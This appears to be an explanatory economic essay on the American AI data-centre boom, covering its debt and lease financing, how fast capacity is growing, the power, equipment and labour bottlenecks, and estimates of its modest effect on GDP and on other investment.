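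The computing equipment in 183 GW of data centres would cost about 5.1 trillion dollars at today's prices. If it lasted five years, companies would have to spend about a trillion dollars a year replacing it to maintain the same capacity. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts all current American spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment at about 840 billion dollars a year, or 2.5 per cent of GDP.

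### From company cash to debt and leases

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent about 97 billion dollars on capital in 2020. Van Nieuwerburgh cites projections of more than 800 billion for 2026, which would for the first time exceed the cash their businesses bring in. The companies have therefore begun to borrow more and to rent data centres owned by other investors. Morgan Stanley expects outsiders to supply more than half of the 2.9 trillion dollars that the companies' extra computing capacity will cost between 2025 and 2028.

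Meta's Hyperion data centre shows how this works. Meta sold 80 per cent of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl for about 2.5 billion dollars, and their joint company then borrowed 27 billion. Meta will rent the site from 2029 under five leases of four years each. It can leave whenever a lease ends, but if the site then sells for less than a guaranteed price, Meta must make up the difference.

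Under American accounting rules, Meta doesn't yet have to list the later leases or the guarantee as debts, although it will certainly have to pay one or the other. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the arrangement costs Meta at least one percentage point more in interest than ordinary borrowing, or over 5 billion dollars in total. He thinks Meta accepts the extra cost because investors value it more highly when it looks like a software company with few physical assets. He also cites an estimate by the rating agency Moody's that the largest cloud companies have promised 970 billion dollars in lease payments, of which 660 billion doesn't appear on their balance sheets.

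He sees several risks in this kind of finance. Debt covers about 90 per cent of Hyperion's value, so a 10 per cent fall in that value would wipe out the owners' stake, and lenders would bear any further loss. Many data centres have a single tenant, and these tenants depend on a few AI companies for much of their business. Late power connections or chip deliveries could leave a project without income, and a building designed for today's chips may not suit later ones. Investors also find it hard to tell who would bear the losses. On the podcast he put the debt issued through such structures at 1.4 trillion dollars, about half of it held by banks.

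*AI's never-before-seen capital grab* (Brown, 2026) reports that Van Nieuwerburgh expects oversupply "sooner or later", as happens in property markets, though he doesn't call the boom a bubble. To earn a 10 per cent return, the infrastructure would need to bring in 3.7 trillion dollars a year within about six years, or roughly 9 per cent of American GDP. That is more than four times software's current share of GDP, though some of the revenue would come from customers abroad.

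Some of what was built could remain useful after a crash. Railways and fibre-optic cables stayed in use for decades after their first owners went bankrupt. New owners could also take over a failed data centre's buildings and power connections, but its chips would lose most of their value within a few years.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* concludes from a case study of Anthropic that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing power. The supply of chips, power and buildings therefore seems a better guide than finance to how fast the boom can go.

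### How fast capacity is growing

The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI, which tracks them with satellite images and permits. A large housing scheme often takes longer than that just to build. Epoch AI records that the biggest site in August 2024 had as much computing power as 80,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The New Carlisle site has since reached the equivalent of about 700,000.

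The growth rate depends heavily on the measure used. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates with International Energy Agency (IEA) figures reported in the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* and in the trade magazine Modern Power Systems.

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the largest site | 230% | 7 months |
| New computing capacity added worldwide each quarter | 150% | 9 months |
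| Power capacity of the largest site | 130% | 10 months |
| Electricity used by AI data centres, 2025 | 50% | 1.7 years |
| Electricity used by all data centres, 2025 | 17% | 4.4 years |
| Electricity used by the whole world, 2025 | 3% | 23 years |

Computing power grows faster than electricity use partly because each generation of chips does more with the same amount of electricity. This is embodied progress, since companies benefit only when they buy new chips. At the largest sites, computing power per watt has risen by roughly 40 per cent a year. The rest of the growth in computing power came from adding more equipment and electricity.

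Growth in new computing capacity has already slowed, from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between generations of chips.

Developers have announced far more data-centre capacity than they are building. In his March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh reported about 50 GW in operation in the United States and 36 GW under construction, while developers' plans could add as much as 200 GW by 2032. Developers have historically abandoned about a third of planned projects. If the 36 GW takes two years to finish, 18 GW will open each year, compared with the average of 23 GW a year that his figure of 183 GW would require.

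If builders completed the 183 GW, American data-centre capacity would grow by about 25 per cent a year, doubling roughly every three years. That is slightly faster than the 22 per cent a year needed to fit a century of growth into a decade. But this projection covers only one kind of capital and assumes that suppliers can keep up.

### What slows the builders down

The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* forecasts that data centres will double their electricity use by 2030 and that AI data centres will triple theirs. Tripling in five years means growth of about 25 per cent a year, half the 2025 rate. The agency reports that supplies of gas turbines, transformers, advanced chips and other computing parts have tightened over the past year. It also says the rush of new projects is straining planning and regulatory systems, delaying grid connections and other approvals.

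#### Grid connections

A 200-megawatt data centre uses as much electricity as 170,000 American households, and it runs almost continuously. Before connecting one, a grid operator has to check whether its lines and power stations can handle the load, and often has to build new ones. More than 2,500 GW of projects are waiting in connection queues worldwide, according to IEA figures in Enlit, an energy trade publication. That total includes solar farms, wind farms and batteries as well as data centres. It probably overstates demand, because developers often apply in several places and build in one.

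Better rules can shorten the wait. In June 2026 the American energy regulator approved a reform that aims to cut connection times from several years to about 90 days. But AEI, a think tank in Washington, points out that the regulator can't speed up permits for transmission lines or find sites for new power stations. Residents can also delay projects. *Data Centers* (Collyns, 2026) describes heated opposition to the boom.

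Electricity supply may be a tighter limit than the connections. At full power, 183 GW of data centres would use as much electricity as 156 million average American households, more than the country has. Yet the IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that total American electricity use will rise by only about 2 per cent a year to 2030. That would add roughly 440 TWh, enough to run about 50 GW of data centres at full power if no other use of electricity grew. Unless the IEA's forecast is much too low, most of Van Nieuwerburgh's 183 GW will either open after 2030 or never be built.

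#### Turbines and transformers

Some developers avoid the queue by generating their own power, usually from gas. Three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines, and buyers can wait several years for delivery. The manufacturers are expanding, but they have reason to be careful about adding factories that might soon stand idle, because orders collapsed after an earlier gas boom in the 2000s.

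Every data centre also needs transformers, which reduce the high voltage of transmission lines to the levels that equipment uses. Large ones are mostly made to order from a special steel, and skilled workers wind much of the copper by hand. Data centres compete for transformers with solar farms, factories and utilities replacing old units.

#### Chip packaging and memory

An AI chip needs very fast access to data, so manufacturers mount the processor and stacks of memory side by side on a single base. This step, called advanced packaging, needs its own factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC does most of it, so making more processors in another country would not by itself increase the supply of finished AI chips.

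Three companies make nearly all the memory. They can switch existing production lines from ordinary memory to the kind that AI chips use. This is much quicker than building a new factory, but switching leaves less memory for phones and laptops. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a study by Federal Reserve staff, found that prices had surged for memory chips and some other goods that data centres need. Software prices also rose, and together these increases were large enough to raise overall inflation.

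#### Electricians

Data centres contain far more wiring and cooling equipment than most buildings, so they rely heavily on electricians, the workers American contractors already have the most trouble finding. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Build the infrastructure, build the AI boom* also lists specialist welders and the technicians who test finished systems as scarce.

Buildings and power connections for 23 GW a year would cost roughly 300 billion dollars. The contractors' rule of thumb of 3,450 workers per billion dollars implies that this would occupy about a million people, or one in eight of today's construction workers. The true number is probably lower because so much of the money goes on factory-made equipment, but the share of electricians would be higher.

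### What the boom has added to GDP

Data-centre spending has made surprisingly little difference to the American economy so far. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to simulate recent history without the boom, and compared the result with what happened. By the third quarter of 2026, the spending had raised GDP by about 0.3 per cent and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points. When he added the rise in AI-related share prices, which makes shareholders richer and leads them to spend more, the total effect was 0.6 per cent on GDP and 0.3 percentage points on unemployment.

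Imports explain most of the gap between the spending and its effect. GDP counts only what a country produces:

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

If an American company buys a 4-million-dollar rack of servers from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by 4 million, so American GDP doesn't change. If the company pays an American contractor a million dollars to install it, GDP rises by a million. Data-centre spending was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman puts the imported share at about 90 per cent for computers and 10 per cent for construction, and assumes that 75 per cent of the extra spending overall went abroad. That leaves about 0.3 per cent of GDP in extra spending at home.

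The American figure understates what the boom has added to world output, because it subtracts imported equipment that counts as output in the countries that make it.

Other estimates of the boom's importance look much larger. Van Nieuwerburgh says in his March draft that AI infrastructure accounted for essentially all American growth in the last quarter of 2025. The Economist's *How America's AI boom drives growth* credits computers, communications equipment and data centres with about a sixth of the growth over an earlier year, and cites another estimate of 40 per cent that includes software and grid upgrades. Furman's approach is better suited to measuring the boom's effect, because it also estimates what would have happened without the boom. In an economy close to full employment, extra demand leads the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, which reduces spending elsewhere. But his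 model may understate the effect. He warns in *What If?* that it tends to show small responses and handles supply chains and the financial system poorly.

The simulation also leaves out productivity gains, both from firms using AI and from the new equipment itself. It covers only demand, following how extra spending moves through the economy. To include productivity, Furman would have needed to know how much more firms produce because of AI, and he considers the signs so far "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues also found only small effects, and thought the recent rise in American productivity growth probably had earlier causes. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

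This omission matters a great deal for forecasts of explosive growth, because optimists expect that growth to come from what AI does once it is running. A simulation of construction spending provides almost no evidence about that. The 0.3 per cent figure is strong evidence only against the idea that building data centres will by itself make a country grow much faster.

### Building more of one thing

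The boom is good evidence that physical capital can grow quickly. When the expected profits were high enough, companies found sites with spare power, brought their own generators and more than doubled the size of the largest data centre every year. Regulators changed rules that had stood in the way. All this happened before robots could do much of the building, so it supports Binder's view that industries can expand very quickly if investors want them to.

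But data centres are a small part of the capital stock. Even if all 50 GW of data centres in the United States were worth as much per gigawatt as new AI sites, their total value would be about 2 trillion dollars, or around 2 per cent of a capital stock three times GDP. If that 2 per cent grew by 50 per cent a year and everything else by 2 per cent, the whole stock would grow by 3 per cent.

If data centres kept growing this fast, the total stock would eventually grow faster too. After five years they would be about 12 per cent of the stock, which would then be growing by 8 per cent a year. If data centres instead grew by 25 per cent a year, the rate at which the IEA expects AI's electricity use to grow, the stock would be growing by only about 3.2 per cent a year after five years. The long-run effect therefore depends on whether power, chips and labour can keep up.

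So far the boom has partly relied on taking those things from other users, which is easiest while the boom is small. Furman finds that private investment outside data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent. Over the past year, construction spending, adjusted for costs, fell by 22 per cent for factories, 13 per cent for offices and 13 per cent for warehouses. The IMF (2026) describes a "two-speed expansion", in which construction, manufacturing and industries sensitive to interest rates are falling behind.

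The boom didn't cause all of this. Demand for offices has been weak since the pandemic, and factory building was falling from a peak that government subsidies had helped create. But Furman's simulation suggests that the boom and the rise in share prices have raised the Federal Reserve's interest rate by about 0.35 percentage points, which makes homes harder to finance.

An economy-wide boom couldn't expand in this way, because every sector would be trying to grow at once. Memory makers can move production lines from laptops to AI chips, and electricians can leave an office block for a data centre, but if the country also wanted more laptops and offices, it would need new factories and newly trained workers. Housing and sewers would be especially disadvantaged, because a town that needs a transformer for a new housing estate orders it from the same factories as the data centres and usually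 can't pay as much to get it sooner.
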